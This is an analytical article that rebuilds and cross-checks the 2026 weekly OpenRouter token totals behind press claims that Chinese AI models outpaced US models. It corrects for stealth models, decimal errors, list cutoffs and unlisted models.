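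The answer came a few days later. On March 18, AlgeriaTech reported, Xiaomi announced that Hunter Alpha was an "early internal test build" of MiMo-V2-Pro. Xiaomi is a Beijing company best known for its phones. With that knowledge, a reader can correct the total for March 9–15:

| Treatment of Hunter Alpha | Chinese models | US models | Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as NBD did | 4.69 | 3.29 | 1.40 |
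| Counted as Chinese | 5.36 | 3.29 | 2.06 |
| Counted as American | 4.69 | 3.96 | 0.73 |

The last row is wrong, but it shows that a reader could tell before March 18 that Chinese models led among the listed models, whoever had made Hunter Alpha. Leaving Hunter Alpha out was cautious, and it understated the Chinese total by 12%.

Other reports of Hunter Alpha's traffic broadly support NBD's count. AlgeriaTech reported 114.6 billion input tokens and 563.8 billion output tokens during the model's anonymous period. The total, 678 billion, is within 2% of NBD's number for March 9–15. But Particle.news' *Xiaomi Names Hunter Alpha as MiMo‑V2‑Pro Test Build After Week of Speculation* put the total since March 11 at more than a trillion, so AlgeriaTech's count probably stops several days before the announcement. AlgeriaTech's split between input and output also looks wrong, because the 1.27 million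 requests it reported would average 444,000 output tokens each, roughly the length of several novels.

OpenRouter's *Xiaomi* (2026), the listing for MiMo-V2-Pro, gives March 18 as the model's release date, so Xiaomi's traffic in the week of March 16–22 was split between the test version, Hunter Alpha, and the official one. OpenRouter evidently ranked them separately. On the March 27 leaderboard, MiMo-V2-Pro had 3.28 trillion tokens, up 1,339%, so it had only 0.23 trillion in the previous seven-day period, March 13–19. Hunter Alpha had been averaging 0.13 trillion tokens a day, so a combined count for that period would have been several times higher.

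Wallstreetcn treated the two versions as one model when it counted five Chinese models in the top nine. This seems to explain why two US totals circulated for the same week. Lv put the US total at 3.536 trillion tokens, up 7.3%. BestHub's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US in Call Volume for Three Weeks* (2026) put it at 2.954 trillion, down 10.3%. Both reported 7.359 trillion for Chinese models that week and 3.294 trillion for US models the week before.

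If the chart's nine named models included both of Xiaomi's versions, six entries would have been Chinese and only three US. Combining Xiaomi's two entries would free a place for the next model down. Lv named four US models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two US totals differ by 0.58 trillion tokens, a plausible count for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had 0.44 trillion a month earlier. The Chinese total would be the same either way, as long as whoever merged Xiaomi's two versions added their tokens together.

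Whether US models gained or lost traffic that week therefore depended on whether one Chinese company's model took up one place or two. The confusion continued the next week. Li reported that US models rose 1.79% to 3.007 trillion tokens, which implies a starting point of 2.954 trillion. The same article said that Anthropic's and Google's listed models fell to 2.99 trillion, which is true only if they started from Lv's 3.536 trillion.

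Merging the versions also exaggerated Chinese growth. Wallstreetcn got a rise of 56.9% by comparing its total of 7.359 trillion tokens, which included Xiaomi's models, with NBD's 4.69 trillion, which left out Hunter Alpha. The rise from the corrected 5.36 trillion was 37%.

A reader rebuilding the series should assign Hunter Alpha to Xiaomi from March 11 onward and add its tokens to MiMo-V2-Pro's. The US total should cover the same number of models in any two weeks being compared, even if that means getting the tenth model from the data interface. AlgeriaTech also identified a second stealth model from the same period, Healer Alpha, as Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Omni. It wasn't among the listed models, so it doesn't affect these totals, but any count that includes lower-ranked models should add it to the Chinese total.

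## How to check the growth rates and the length of the lead

Most press reports printed a percentage change next to each weekly total. Dividing the total by one plus the change gives the previous week's total, so a reader can use each report to check the one before it. The same calculation fills in the totals for the week of February 23–March 1, when US models were ahead again.

### The 127% rise

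The 127% rise took two weeks, not three as the February reports said. The percentage comes from comparing the first and last of three consecutive weekly totals (2.27, 4.12 and 5.16 trillion tokens), and those two weeks are only two weeks apart.

The Chinese total rose 81% in the first step and 25% in the second. The combined rise is 127% rather than 106% because the 25% applies to a total that had already grown (1.815 × 1.252 = 2.27). Growth averaged 51% a week, or 31% if "three weeks" is taken literally. Both averages hide how sharply growth slowed.

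The choice of end date matters even more. February 2–8 was the last full week before MiniMax released M2.5, and February 16–22 was the peak. Measured from February 2–8, the rise was only 37% by March 1 and 85% by March 8.

### The missing week

NBD's March 9 headline put the Chinese total for March 2–8 at 4.19 trillion tokens, up 34.9%. Dividing 4.19 by 1.349 gives 3.11 trillion for the week before. The US total for March 2–8 was 3.63 trillion, after a reported fall of 8.5%, and 3.63 / 0.915 is 3.97 trillion. That completes the table of national totals, in trillions of tokens:

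| Calendar week, 2026 | Chinese models | Change | US models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2–8 | 2.27 | | | |
| February 9–15 | 4.12 | +81% | 2.94 | |
| February 16–22 | 5.16 | +25% | 2.7 | −8% |
| February 23–March 1 | 3.11 | −40% | 3.97 | +47% |
| March 2–8 | 4.19 | +35% | 3.63 | −8.5% |

US models therefore led by 0.86 trillion tokens in the week of February 23–March 1. Many of the stories about Chinese models overtaking US ones, including those from GMT8 Press, TVB News and CGTN's *Chinese AI models overtake U.S. rivals in global token usage* (2026), came out that week.

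The 47% rise for US models is probably too high. NBD's US total for February 16–22 seems to leave out Arcee AI's Trinity, and with Trinity included the rise would be about 26%.

Later reports support a US lead in the missing week. NBD reported in a March 9 headline that Chinese models had passed the US "again", and on March 16 Song reported that they had led for two consecutive weeks. If they had led since February 9, it would have been five weeks. Lv and Wallstreetcn both called March 16–22 the third week of the lead, which also puts its start at March 2. So even without the 8.5% figure, a reader can tell that the US total for the missing week was at least 3.11 trillion tokens.

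A direct figure would still be better than one worked out backwards. The data interface request described earlier returns the rows for that week.

Counts for individual models offer a rough check until someone adds up those rows. Dataconomy put M2.5 at 2.45 trillion tokens in its best week. A 37% fall from there leaves 1.54 trillion, a little under the 1.7 trillion CGTN reported on February 28 for a seven-day window that started and ended two days earlier. Subtracting 1.54 trillion from the recovered 3.11 trillion leaves 1.57 trillion for other Chinese models. CGTN gave DeepSeek V3.2 about 0.8 trillion and Kimi K2.5 more than 0.6 trillion, so those two could account for nearly all of it.

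### How the list exaggerated the fall and the recovery

If M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 were the only Chinese models listed in the missing week, US models probably had the other six places. In CGTN's February 28 figures, GLM-5, which had dropped off the list, still had more than 0.6 trillion tokens. Adding 0.6 trillion to the recovered Chinese total raises it to 3.71 trillion and reduces the fall from 40% to 28%.

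Adding GLM-5 to the Chinese total still couldn't have closed the US lead of 0.86 trillion tokens. The six US models had 3.97 trillion tokens in total, an average of 0.66 trillion, so the smallest had at most 0.66 trillion, and GLM-5 had fewer than the smallest.

The rise the following week, by contrast, is probably overstated. The Chinese total went up by 1.08 trillion tokens. M2.5 supplied about 0.32 trillion of that, and the rest seems to have come from Step 3.5 Flash joining the list with about 0.75 trillion. Step 3.5 Flash probably had some traffic before then, which the chart counted under "Others". Depending on how much, the same four Chinese models grew by between 11% and 35%.

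After the 34.9% rise, the Chinese total was still 19% below its February peak of 5.16 trillion tokens, because it had fallen 40% and needed a 66% rise to recover. The total for March 9–15 was also below the peak, at 4.69 trillion, but adding Hunter Alpha raises it to 5.36 trillion, which is above the peak. Without Hunter Alpha, Chinese models first passed the peak in the week of March 16–22.

### The misplaced decimal point

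A headline about the week of March 2–8 gave the Chinese total as "41.9 trillion" tokens, ten times too high. A week later, GMT8 Press' *46.9 trillion Tokens! China's AI large model call volume* (2026) had the same error in its headline but the correct figure, 4.69 trillion, in its text.

Translation may be the cause. Chinese writes a trillion as 万亿, or ten thousand (万) times a hundred million (亿). Neither unit has a one-word English equivalent, so a translator who converts them separately can add or drop a zero at either step.

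Growth rates don't reveal a tenfold error in the totals, because multiplying every total by ten leaves the percentages unchanged. The quickest check uses the top model's total. M2.5 ranked first in both weeks, with 1.87 and then 1.75 trillion tokens, so nine listed models couldn't have totaled more than 16.8 trillion in the first week or 15.8 trillion in the second, even if all nine had been Chinese.

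The platform total gives a similar limit. BestHub put it at 20.4 trillion tokens for March 16–22, up 20.7%, so it was 16.9 trillion in the week of March 9–15. A Chinese total of 46.9 trillion would have been nearly three times the traffic of all models on OpenRouter combined. The 41.9 trillion was also more than the 39.9 trillion Codesota counted for all the Chinese labs it tracked over the last four weeks of its data combined. Those weeks ran into mid-April, when volumes were much higher. The whole platform didn't handle 41.9 trillion tokens in a week until June.

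### The lead from March to December

The next table follows the comparison from the second week of March. The last column shows how many weeks in a row Chinese models had led, according to the press.

| Calendar week, 2026 | Chinese models (trillions) | US models (trillions) | Ratio | Weeks in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 9–15 | 4.69 | 3.29 | 1.4 | 2 |
| March 16–22 | 7.36 | 2.95 | 2.5 | 3 |
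| March 23–29 | 9.86 | 3.01 | 3.3 | 4 |
| March 30–April 5 | 12.96 | 3.03 | 4.3 | 5 |
| June 1–7 | 14.19 | 3.20 | 4.4 | 6 |
| June 22–28 | 20.39 | 4.25 | 4.8 | 9 |
| July 27–August 2 | 28.13 | 4.38 | 6.4 | 14 |
| August 3–9 | 34.25 | 9.17 | 3.7 | 15 |
| September 7–13 | 61.2 | 21.8 | 2.8 | 20 |
| October 5–11 | 86.74 | 18.97 | 4.6 | 24 |
| November 2–8 | 116.18 | 13.98 | 8.3 | 28 |
| November 16–22 | 111.16 | 19.21 | 5.8 | 30 |
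| November 30–December 6 | 135.43 | 21.26 | 6.4 | 32 |

Reports covering neighboring weeks give consistent figures. GMT8 Press' *The number of calls to large AI models in China increased* (2026) reported rises of 31.48% for Chinese models and 0.76% for US ones in the week of March 30–April 5. Working backwards from that week's totals gives 9.86 trillion and 3.01 trillion tokens for the week before, the same totals that Li reported. The same calculation on the August figures in *连续15周霸榜！中国AI大模型调用量缘何跑赢美国？* (2026), from 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, gives the totals in Song (2026), *前五全是中国产品！中国AI大模型调用量连续十四周领跑*. This agreement mainly shows that outlets copied NBD's series accurately, and it would not reveal an error in the series itself.

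The size of China's lead has varied far more than which country leads. The ratio of Chinese to US tokens reached 14.1 to 1 in late July, then fell to 2.8 to 1 by mid-September as use of US models grew faster. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a US model, was the most used on OpenRouter in that September week, with 18.2 trillion tokens according to Yicai Global. Chinese models still led as a group because more of them were on the list.

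The last row of the table counts the top ten models instead of nine. Its source is 第一财经's *中国大模型调用量连续32周霸榜，DeepSeek拿下两项第一* (2026), from Yicai's Chinese-language newsroom. The tenth model was one of Z.ai's, so the change slightly favors China. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 1017 had 85.9 trillion tokens and the other nine models shared about 71 trillion, so the smallest of those nine had at most about 7.9 trillion, less than 6% of the Chinese total.

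That total was 18.4% lower than the week before, while the US total was 16.4% higher. Chinese models must therefore have processed about 166 trillion tokens in the week of November 23–29, roughly nine times the US total of 18.27 trillion.

### The break in April

The table's count of consecutive weeks with Chinese models in the lead restarts between early April and June. Chinese models had led for five straight weeks by April 5. If they had kept leading, June 1–7 would have been the 14th week, but the Chinese technology news site IT之家 called it the sixth in *中国AI大模型周调用量连续六周超越美国，前四名均为国产模型* (2026).

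Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* called November 16–22 the 30th week in a row, which makes April 27–May 3 the first. Counting back from any other week in the table from June onward gives the same starting week.

US models must therefore have been level or ahead in the week of April 20–26, because otherwise the current run would have started earlier. They may have taken the lead that week or in either of the two weeks before it, so the leader in the weeks of April 6–12 and April 13–19 remains uncertain.

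Reports on the platform's total tokens help narrow down how Chinese models lost the lead, but not exactly when. NBD reported in its April 20 headline that tokens across all models had fallen for two weeks after rising for ten. IT之家 reported that June 1–7 was the seventh straight week of growth, which fits NBD's report and puts the low point at April 13–19. If Chinese models lost the lead only in the week of April 20–26, they lost it while total tokens were growing again.

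The change was large, whenever it came. Chinese models led by 9.93 trillion tokens on April 5, and that lead had disappeared within three weeks. Based on the changes IT之家 reported, the totals by the end of May were 11.13 trillion for China and 4.24 trillion for the US. If the US total was also around 4.2 trillion in late April, the Chinese total must have fallen by about two-thirds from its April 5 level.

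A fall that steep is plausible because the early April total depended heavily on two new models. *Chinese AI models take top six spots in global usage rankings* (2026), published by CCPIT, China's official trade promotion body, reported 4.6 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus (free) and 1.64 trillion for Qwen3.6 Plus Preview. Together they made up 48% of the Chinese total.

A reader can find the exact week and size of the US lead by repeating the data interface request for April 6–May 3. The first three weeks cover the gap, and the fourth should show Chinese models ahead again.

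By NBD's method, Chinese models led in at least 39 of the 43 calendar weeks from February 9 to December 6: two in February, five in March and early April, and all 32 since April 27. US models led in the last week of February and were level or ahead in the week of April 20–26. The claim that Chinese models have led since February is therefore close but wrong. 华侨网's claim that they have led "since April" is right only if it means since the last few days of that month.

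Press counts of consecutive weeks can also be wrong. IT之家 reported that the Chinese total had grown for three weeks in a row by June 7. Three weeks later, *中国AI大模型调用量连续九周领跑，美国份额一年内从72%跌至33%* (Song, 2026) reported five weeks of growth, although IT之家's count would have reached six by then. The two reports disagree about whether the Chinese total rose or fell in the week of May 18–24. This doesn't affect the length of the lead, which both count from the same week.

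### Later growth rates

The biggest distortion in the later figures came from another stealth model. Song reported that the Chinese total rose 50.96% to 86.74 trillion tokens in the week of October 5–11. The increase was 29.3 trillion, but the platform total grew by only about 6 trillion. Most of the new Chinese traffic must have come from models that NBD hadn't counted as Chinese the week before.

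Space Bunny Alpha is the likely source. It joined OpenRouter on September 23 and had 13.9 trillion tokens by the end of that week. *中国AI大模型调用量连续二十二周领跑* (Song, 2026) reports an outside test in which 50 texts produced exactly the same token counts in Space Bunny Alpha as in MiniMax's models. This suggests that MiniMax built it, though the company hadn't confirmed this at the time. The model ranked first in the week of September 28–October 4, then fell off the list.

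NBD gave no token count for Space Bunny Alpha's week in first place, but a reader can work out a minimum from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked below it that week. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's count rose 60% the next week to 41 trillion tokens, so it was about 25.6 trillion the week before. Space Bunny Alpha had at least that many.

| Chinese total (trillions) | September 28–October 4 | October 5–11 | Change |
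|---|---|---|---|
| As NBD counted it | 57.5 | 86.7 | +51% |
| With Space Bunny Alpha | at least 83.1 | 86.7 | at most +4% |

The corrected rise is close to the platform's growth of 3.61%. If the tokenizer test was right, most of the apparent surge in Chinese usage came from users of an anonymous Chinese model switching to named ones when it disappeared.

Models that join the list distort US growth in the same way. Song reported that US tokens rose 87% in the week of July 27–August 2, when GPT-5.6 Luna first made the list with 1.95 trillion tokens. Luna's own tokens had risen 456%, so it had about 0.35 trillion the week before, which that week's US total left out. Adding them to that total lowers the US rise to 63%, provided no other US model joined or left the list.

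Two reports from November give suspiciously similar platform figures for different weeks. DoNews' *全球AI大模型周调用量榜单出炉，中国产品拿下前五中四席* put the platform total for November 2–8 at 210 trillion tokens, up 8.25%. Yicai Global gave the same total for November 16–22, with almost the same change, 8.2%. The Chinese and US totals in the two reports differ, so Yicai Global's reporter may have updated those and accidentally kept an old platform total.

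This could explain why the press figures for November 9–15 imply 194 trillion tokens while OpenRouter reports 182 trillion. The 194 trillion is worked backwards from Yicai Global's 210 trillion. If the 210 trillion belonged to November 2–8, the 194 trillion would be the total for October 26–November 1, and the two sources would no longer conflict. They agree well for November 23–29, when 第一财经 reported 252 trillion and OpenRouter 250 trillion. The rows for November 16–22 would settle whether the 210 trillion belongs to that week.

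The two sources differ more for late 2025, which affects any claim about growth over a year. Yicai Global put the platform total at 7.18 trillion tokens for the week ended November 24, 2025. OpenRouter reports 5.4 trillion for the week of December 1. On Yicai Global's figures, usage grew 29-fold in the year to November 22, 2026. OpenRouter's figure for the year to the week of November 9 is 39-fold, even though its final weekly total is smaller.

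## Does the lead survive when unlisted models are counted?

Counting unlisted models could reverse the Chinese lead for February 9–15. The larger lead for February 16–22 would more likely than not survive, but nobody appears to have published the count needed to confirm this. In the four weeks to mid-April, Chinese models were so far ahead that tokens from unlisted models couldn't change the result.

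### How much the national totals leave out

NBD's two totals for February 16–22 add up to 7.86 trillion tokens, and Chinese models had 66% of that. February press coverage also gave 13.95 trillion tokens as the total for the top ten models. If that figure is actually the total for the whole platform, the listed Chinese models had only 37% of OpenRouter's traffic, the listed US models had 19%, and unlisted models had the other 44%.

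The 13.95 trillion figure is too large to be the total for ten models. The top ten add up to 9.2 trillion tokens on the February 22 leaderboard and 8.2 trillion on OpenRouter's February 25 leaderboard, and Gülen's top-ten total was 8.7 trillion. The top-ten label may come from counting "Others" as the tenth entry in the chart, which would make 13.95 trillion the total for the whole platform.

The week covered by the 13.95 trillion figure is less clear. On the discussion site Lemmy, the user humanspiral gave the platform's total as 10 trillion tokens for the week of February 2. Gülen's article of February 25 gave 12.1 trillion. According to NBD's April 20 headline, the platform total had risen for ten weeks before it began to fall, so larger totals in February should belong to later weeks. The simplest arrangement is 10 trillion for February 2–8, 12.1 trillion for February 9–15 and 13.95 trillion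 for February 16–22.

That order fits the listed models fairly well. The Chinese total rose by 1.85 trillion tokens between the first two weeks, which would account for most of the platform's rise of 2.1 trillion. If the 13.95 trillion was for February 9–15, the platform would have grown by nearly 4 trillion in one week, with more than half of that growth coming from outside the Chinese total. But one user's round number is weak evidence, and Gülen presented the 12.1 trillion as current, so it is safer to try 13.95 trillion for both weeks as well.

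### The reversal test

Let C and U be the token totals for the listed Chinese and US models, and let R be the total for all unlisted models. Let c and u be the Chinese and US shares of R. These shares needn't add up to 100%, because some unlisted models come from other countries.

Across the whole platform, Chinese models had C + cR tokens and US models had U + uR. US models led if

U + uR > C + cR.

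Writing G for the Chinese lead among listed models, C − U, and rearranging gives

u − c > G / R.

US models led overall if their share of the remainder exceeded the Chinese share by more than G/R. The table applies this test to weeks with a published platform total, using 13.95 trillion as the total for both February weeks. Token figures are in trillions.

| Calendar week, 2026 | Platform total | Unlisted remainder (R) | Chinese lead (G) | US margin needed in the remainder |
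|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 9–15 | 13.95 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 17 points |
| February 16–22 | 13.95 | 6.09 | 2.46 | 40 points |
| March 9–15 | 16.9 | 8.92 | 1.40 | 16 points |
| March 16–22 | 20.4 | 10.09 | 4.41 | 44 points |
| October 5–11 | 172 | 66.3 | 67.8 | Over 100 points |
| November 23–29 | 252 | 68 | 148 | Over 100 points |

A margin above 100 points is impossible, so the Chinese lead in the last two weeks holds whatever the remainder contained.

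The Chinese lead for February 9–15 is less secure than the next week's because it was half as large and unlisted models handled more tokens. Suppose that in both weeks US models had 60% of the unlisted tokens, Chinese models had 30%, and models from elsewhere had 10%. Counting those tokens would add more to the US total than to the Chinese total, by 30% of the unlisted tokens. In the first week that difference is 2.07 trillion tokens, which would put US models ahead by 0.89 trillion. In the second it is 1.83 trillion, and Chinese models would still lead by 0.63 trillion.

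A first-week total of 12.1 trillion tokens shrinks the remainder to 5.04 trillion, which raises the margin needed to 23 points. If 13.95 trillion was instead the total for February 9–15, the following week's total was higher, and the 40-point margin should be somewhat lower.

China's lead in the second week of March was about as insecure as it was in the first week of the February lead. Counting Hunter Alpha as Chinese raises the margin needed to overturn the lead that week from 16 to 25 points. For March 16–22, the table uses the totals in BestHub's report, which count 49% of the platform's tokens for neither country.

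### Totals by model author

Counts by model author, which combine all of a company's models, are the best evidence of what the remainder contains. A company with ten moderately popular models may rank among the largest authors even if none of its models is among the nine named in the weekly chart.

OpenAI had no model in the top ten on either late-February 2026 leaderboard, so it contributed nothing to NBD's US total for that period. But in data captured on April 14, Codesota found that OpenAI had 9.8% of OpenRouter's tokens over the last four weeks, down from 11.4% a year earlier.

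These are Codesota's counts for those four weeks:

| Chinese authors | Tokens (trillions) | US authors | Tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | 9.90 | Google | 10.15 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 9.71 | Anthropic | 9.44 |
| MiniMax | 7.24 | OpenAI | 7.47 |
| DeepSeek | 4.84 | xAI | 0.74 |
| Z.ai | 4.58 | Nvidia | 0.23 |
| StepFun | 3.66 | | |
| **Total** | **39.9** | **Total** | **28.0** |

The Chinese lead would survive even if all the unlisted models were American. Chinese authors had 52% of all tokens and the named US authors had 37%, a lead of 11.9 trillion tokens. The remaining 11% is about 8.3 trillion tokens. It includes companies outside the top nine in a given week, and one of these is Moonshot, which is Chinese, so the Chinese figure is probably a little low.

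The lead was also much smaller than NBD's totals suggested. Chinese authors had 1.4 times as many tokens as US authors, whereas the ratio among listed models was 3.3 to 1 for March 23–29 and 4.3 to 1 for the week after.

Most of the difference comes from unlisted US models. At NBD's rate of about 3 trillion tokens a week, listed US models would have had at most 12 trillion over the four weeks, or 43% of the 28 trillion Codesota counted. NBD's Chinese totals for just two of those weeks add up to 22.8 trillion, or 57% of Codesota's Chinese count. The list therefore covered a much larger share of Chinese usage than of US usage.

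The last of Codesota's four weeks was probably incomplete. Codesota's counts imply a platform total of about 76 trillion tokens, but four weeks at the level of March 16–22 would have come to almost 82 trillion, and traffic was still growing until April 5. A partial week lowers both countries' totals, so it affects the ratio between them less than the token counts themselves.

Two other sources support similar conclusions but are harder to use. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Chinese models carried more than 60% of OpenRouter's traffic and US models about 30%, down from roughly 70% a year earlier. At those shares, Chinese models lead by about 2 to 1, which is too much for the remaining 10% to reverse. But the same article put the platform's total at just over 20 trillion tokens a week. Listed Chinese models alone had 34 trillion in the week of August 3–9, so at least some of the article's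 figures were probably out of date.

The other is a CNBC investigation published on July 7. According to Park (2026), writing for the news site Forkast, it found that Chinese models had at least 30% of "enterprise token volume" in every week since February 8, with a peak of 46%. The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter* described the same percentages as shares of the platform's traffic. Park's description is more likely to be right, because Codesota's four-week average of 52% is above CNBC's single-week peak.

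So CNBC's range covers only part of the platform. Within that part, non-Chinese models always had more than half of the tokens. Unless models from other countries had a sizable share of those tokens, US models were still ahead among enterprise customers in February.

### What the remainder probably held in February

NBD's total for the week of February 16–22 left out several identifiable US models. OpenAI's models would account for 1.4 trillion tokens if they had 10% of the platform's total, as they did in April. Arcee AI's Trinity had about 0.46 trillion and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 0.44 trillion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was a few days old, had about 0.3 trillion.

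Together they had 2.6 trillion tokens, 43% of the remainder. Adding them to NBD's 2.7 trillion brings the US total to 5.3 trillion, slightly more than the 5.16 trillion for listed Chinese models. This US total still excludes every smaller model from Google, Anthropic and xAI. The Chinese lead that week therefore depends on unlisted Chinese models, such as MiniMax's M2.1, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen models.

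Chinese models dominated open-weight usage, but most of the unlisted open-weight tokens may not have been theirs. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, put Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter at 72.7% in January. At that share, the 5.16 trillion tokens from listed Chinese models would imply at least 1.9 trillion from other countries' open models. Trinity accounts for about a quarter of that, and the rest would come from unlisted models. Some of those tokens may be from OpenAI's open-weight models, so they can't simply be added to the 2.6 trillion.

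Another estimate uses a rough US share for the whole platform. A straight line from Fortune's 70% in August 2025 to Codesota's 37% in early April 2026 gives a share of about 44% for mid-February. The midpoint of Fortune's own two figures, 70% and 30%, is 50%. The next table shows how many unlisted tokens Chinese models would have needed to match the US at each share.

| US share of the platform | February 9–15, if the total was 13.95 | February 9–15, if it was 12.1 | February 16–22, if it was 13.95 |
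|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 1.0 trillion | 0.4 trillion | None |
| 44% | 2.0 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.0 trillion |
| 50% | 2.9 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 1.8 trillion |

In the second week, at 44%, Chinese models needed about 16% of the remainder to stay level. Two or three models the size of those just below the list would have been enough. In the first week, Chinese models needed 24% to 29%, which is possible but harder to assume.

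The Chinese total for that first week may be missing a stealth model. Pony Alpha was on OpenRouter in early February, and humanspiral identified it as a preview of GLM-5. If NBD left out Pony Alpha, as it later left out Hunter Alpha, adding the model's tokens to the Chinese total would narrow the gap. The published reports don't give its token count for that week.

If US models had 50% of the remainder, even the second week's lead becomes doubtful, because Chinese models would have needed 30% of it to stay ahead. The straight-line estimate could easily be off by that much, since Chinese usage jumped when M2.5 came out instead of rising steadily.

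### How the cutoff moves the totals

If a country's total includes only models in the top nine, a model that falls from ninth to tenth place no longer contributes any tokens to it. On the February 22 leaderboard, Trinity was ninth with 444 billion tokens and Gemini 2.5 Flash was tenth with 437 billion. Trinity made the top nine by a margin of 7 billion tokens, less than 2%.

Both of those models are American, so swapping them would barely change the US total. If a US model replaced a Chinese one of that size, the Chinese total would fall by about 0.44 trillion tokens and the US total would rise by the same amount. The Chinese lead would shrink by about 0.88 trillion, three-quarters of the lead for February 9–15.

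A change in the number of models counted probably explains all of the US fall from 2.94 trillion tokens to 2.7 trillion in the week of February 16–22, because the leading US models didn't lose traffic as a group. OpenRouter's February 25 leaderboard gives each model's percentage change since February 11–17 but not whether it rose or fell. The February 22 leaderboard covers a window between those two periods, and usually shows which it was. For example, Grok 4.1 Fast changed by 29% to 0.71 trillion, so it had either 0.55 or 1.01 trillion before. The February 22 leaderboard shows 0.64 trillion, which fits only a rise from 0.55 trillion.

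| Tokens (trillions) | February 11–17, worked backwards | February 15–21 | February 18–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.58 or 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| **Four US models** | **2.55 or 2.67** | **2.66** | **2.76** |

The four US models had about 2.6 trillion tokens in a window starting two days after NBD's first February week. NBD's US total for that week, 2.94 trillion, is about 0.3 trillion higher, roughly the size of one more model near the bottom of the list. Its total for the following week, 2.7 trillion, matches the four models alone. So NBD probably counted five US models in the first week and four in the second. Including Trinity raises the second week's total to about 3.15 trillion, so the US total rises 7% between the two weeks instead of falling 8%.

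If NBD overlooked Trinity, that part of the fall comes from an omission, not the cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a clearer case of the cutoff. Its usage rose from about 6 billion tokens in February 11–17 to 448 billion in February 18–24, when it ranked tenth. Use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was declining over the same period. The news site AIgazine reported 711 billion tokens for that model on an earlier leaderboard, apparently from the start of February.

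Some customers were presumably moving from one Claude version to the next. The US total would then include the drop in the listed version's tokens but not the rise in the unlisted version's. The two versions' combined tokens rose from about 0.63 trillion in February 11–17 to about 0.96 trillion in February 18–24.

### The 14-to-1 week in July

The largest ratio of Chinese to US tokens in NBD's series is for July 20–26. The US total reportedly fell 68% to 2.34 trillion tokens, and the Chinese total was 14.1 times as large. These figures imply a Chinese total of 33.0 trillion and a US total of 7.3 trillion the week before, so the total for listed US models fell by about 5 trillion tokens in a week.

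The rebound came mainly from a change in which models were listed. GPT-5.6 Luna, which the US total had previously left out, accounted for 1.95 trillion of the following week's 2.04 trillion-token increase.

It is harder to tell how much of the fall had the same cause. A model off the list must have fewer tokens than any model on it. If the 2.34 trillion came from a single US model, each model that dropped off had less than that, so at least three would have had to drop off to account for the missing 5 trillion without any real loss of traffic. If two US models remained, the smaller had at most 1.17 trillion, and at least five others would have had to drop off.

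Three is plausible, but five would mean that seven of the previous week's nine listed models were American, which is hard to believe for a week when Chinese models led. So either the US total had shrunk to one model, or some US models really lost a lot of traffic, which the end of a free promotion could cause.

The 14-to-1 ratio almost certainly exaggerates the gap across the platform. Fortune's shares for that summer imply a ratio nearer 2 to 1. In the week of the 14-to-1 ratio, the listed models alone processed 35.3 trillion tokens. If US models had 30% of the platform's traffic that week, they processed at least 10.6 trillion tokens, more than four times the total reported for them. Even with a 15% share, they would have processed at least 5.3 trillion.

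There is little doubt that Chinese models led that week, even counting unlisted models. To reverse the lead, US models would have had to be ahead of Chinese models by more than 30.7 trillion tokens among the unlisted ones.

### The recount that would settle February

Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues split the whole platform's traffic by the models' country of origin, but their data end in late 2025. Codesota plots the Chinese share for every week, including those in February, but prints figures only for the first and last four weeks of its data. Reading the two February points off that chart would be a quick first check, though the chart compares model authors and leaves the smallest ones in "Other".

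The data interface gives a better answer, because its 50 named models leave a smaller remainder than the chart's nine. The calculation has four steps:

1. Request February 9–22, grouped by week.
2. Assign each of the named models to its author's country, counting free versions separately from paid ones and Pony Alpha as Chinese.
3. For each week, add up the Chinese tokens and the US tokens, leaving models from other countries out of both sums.
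4. Subtract the smaller sum from the larger and compare the difference with "other".

If the difference between the Chinese and US totals is larger than "other", the leading country also led on the whole platform. If it is smaller, the reversal test applies again with the new numbers. Suppose that, among the top 50, Chinese models had 6.3 trillion tokens and US models 5.9 trillion, and that "other" was 1 trillion. To overtake, US models' share of "other" would have to exceed Chinese models' share by more than 40 percentage points.

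When the result is that close, a reader can also count models outside the top 50. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) rebuilt weekly token counts for every model from 437 Internet Archive copies of OpenRouter's rankings page, saved between November 2023 and October 2026. The data behind the pages included complete weekly series for all models until May 2026, so it covers February.

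Zhang and colleagues studied how quickly models lose revenue to newer ones, but their data would also work for a count by country. They matched models carrying 81% to 97% of tokens since mid-2024 to versions that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had tested. The unmatched tokens came mostly from community fine-tunes and small models. The choice between the author's country and the original model's country matters most for these models, so a close result should be calculated both ways.

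## What moved the numbers from week to week

Token counts for individual models show that new models account for nearly all of the Chinese rise in February, and that most of the fall came from the same models losing traffic. It is harder to establish why developers adopted those models and then used them less, because the only evidence for most of the proposed causes is their timing.

### The February launches

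Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on January 27, according to the model's OpenRouter listing, *MoonshotAI* (2026). Z.ai followed with GLM-5 on February 11 and MiniMax with M2.5 a day later.

Kimi K2.5 accounted for much of the early growth. KrASIA reported that the model had processed 4.02 trillion tokens in February as of the 26th. Subtracting its use after February 7, as shown on the leaderboards, leaves about 1.1 trillion for February 1–7. That is roughly half of NBD's total for all listed Chinese models in the week of February 2–8.

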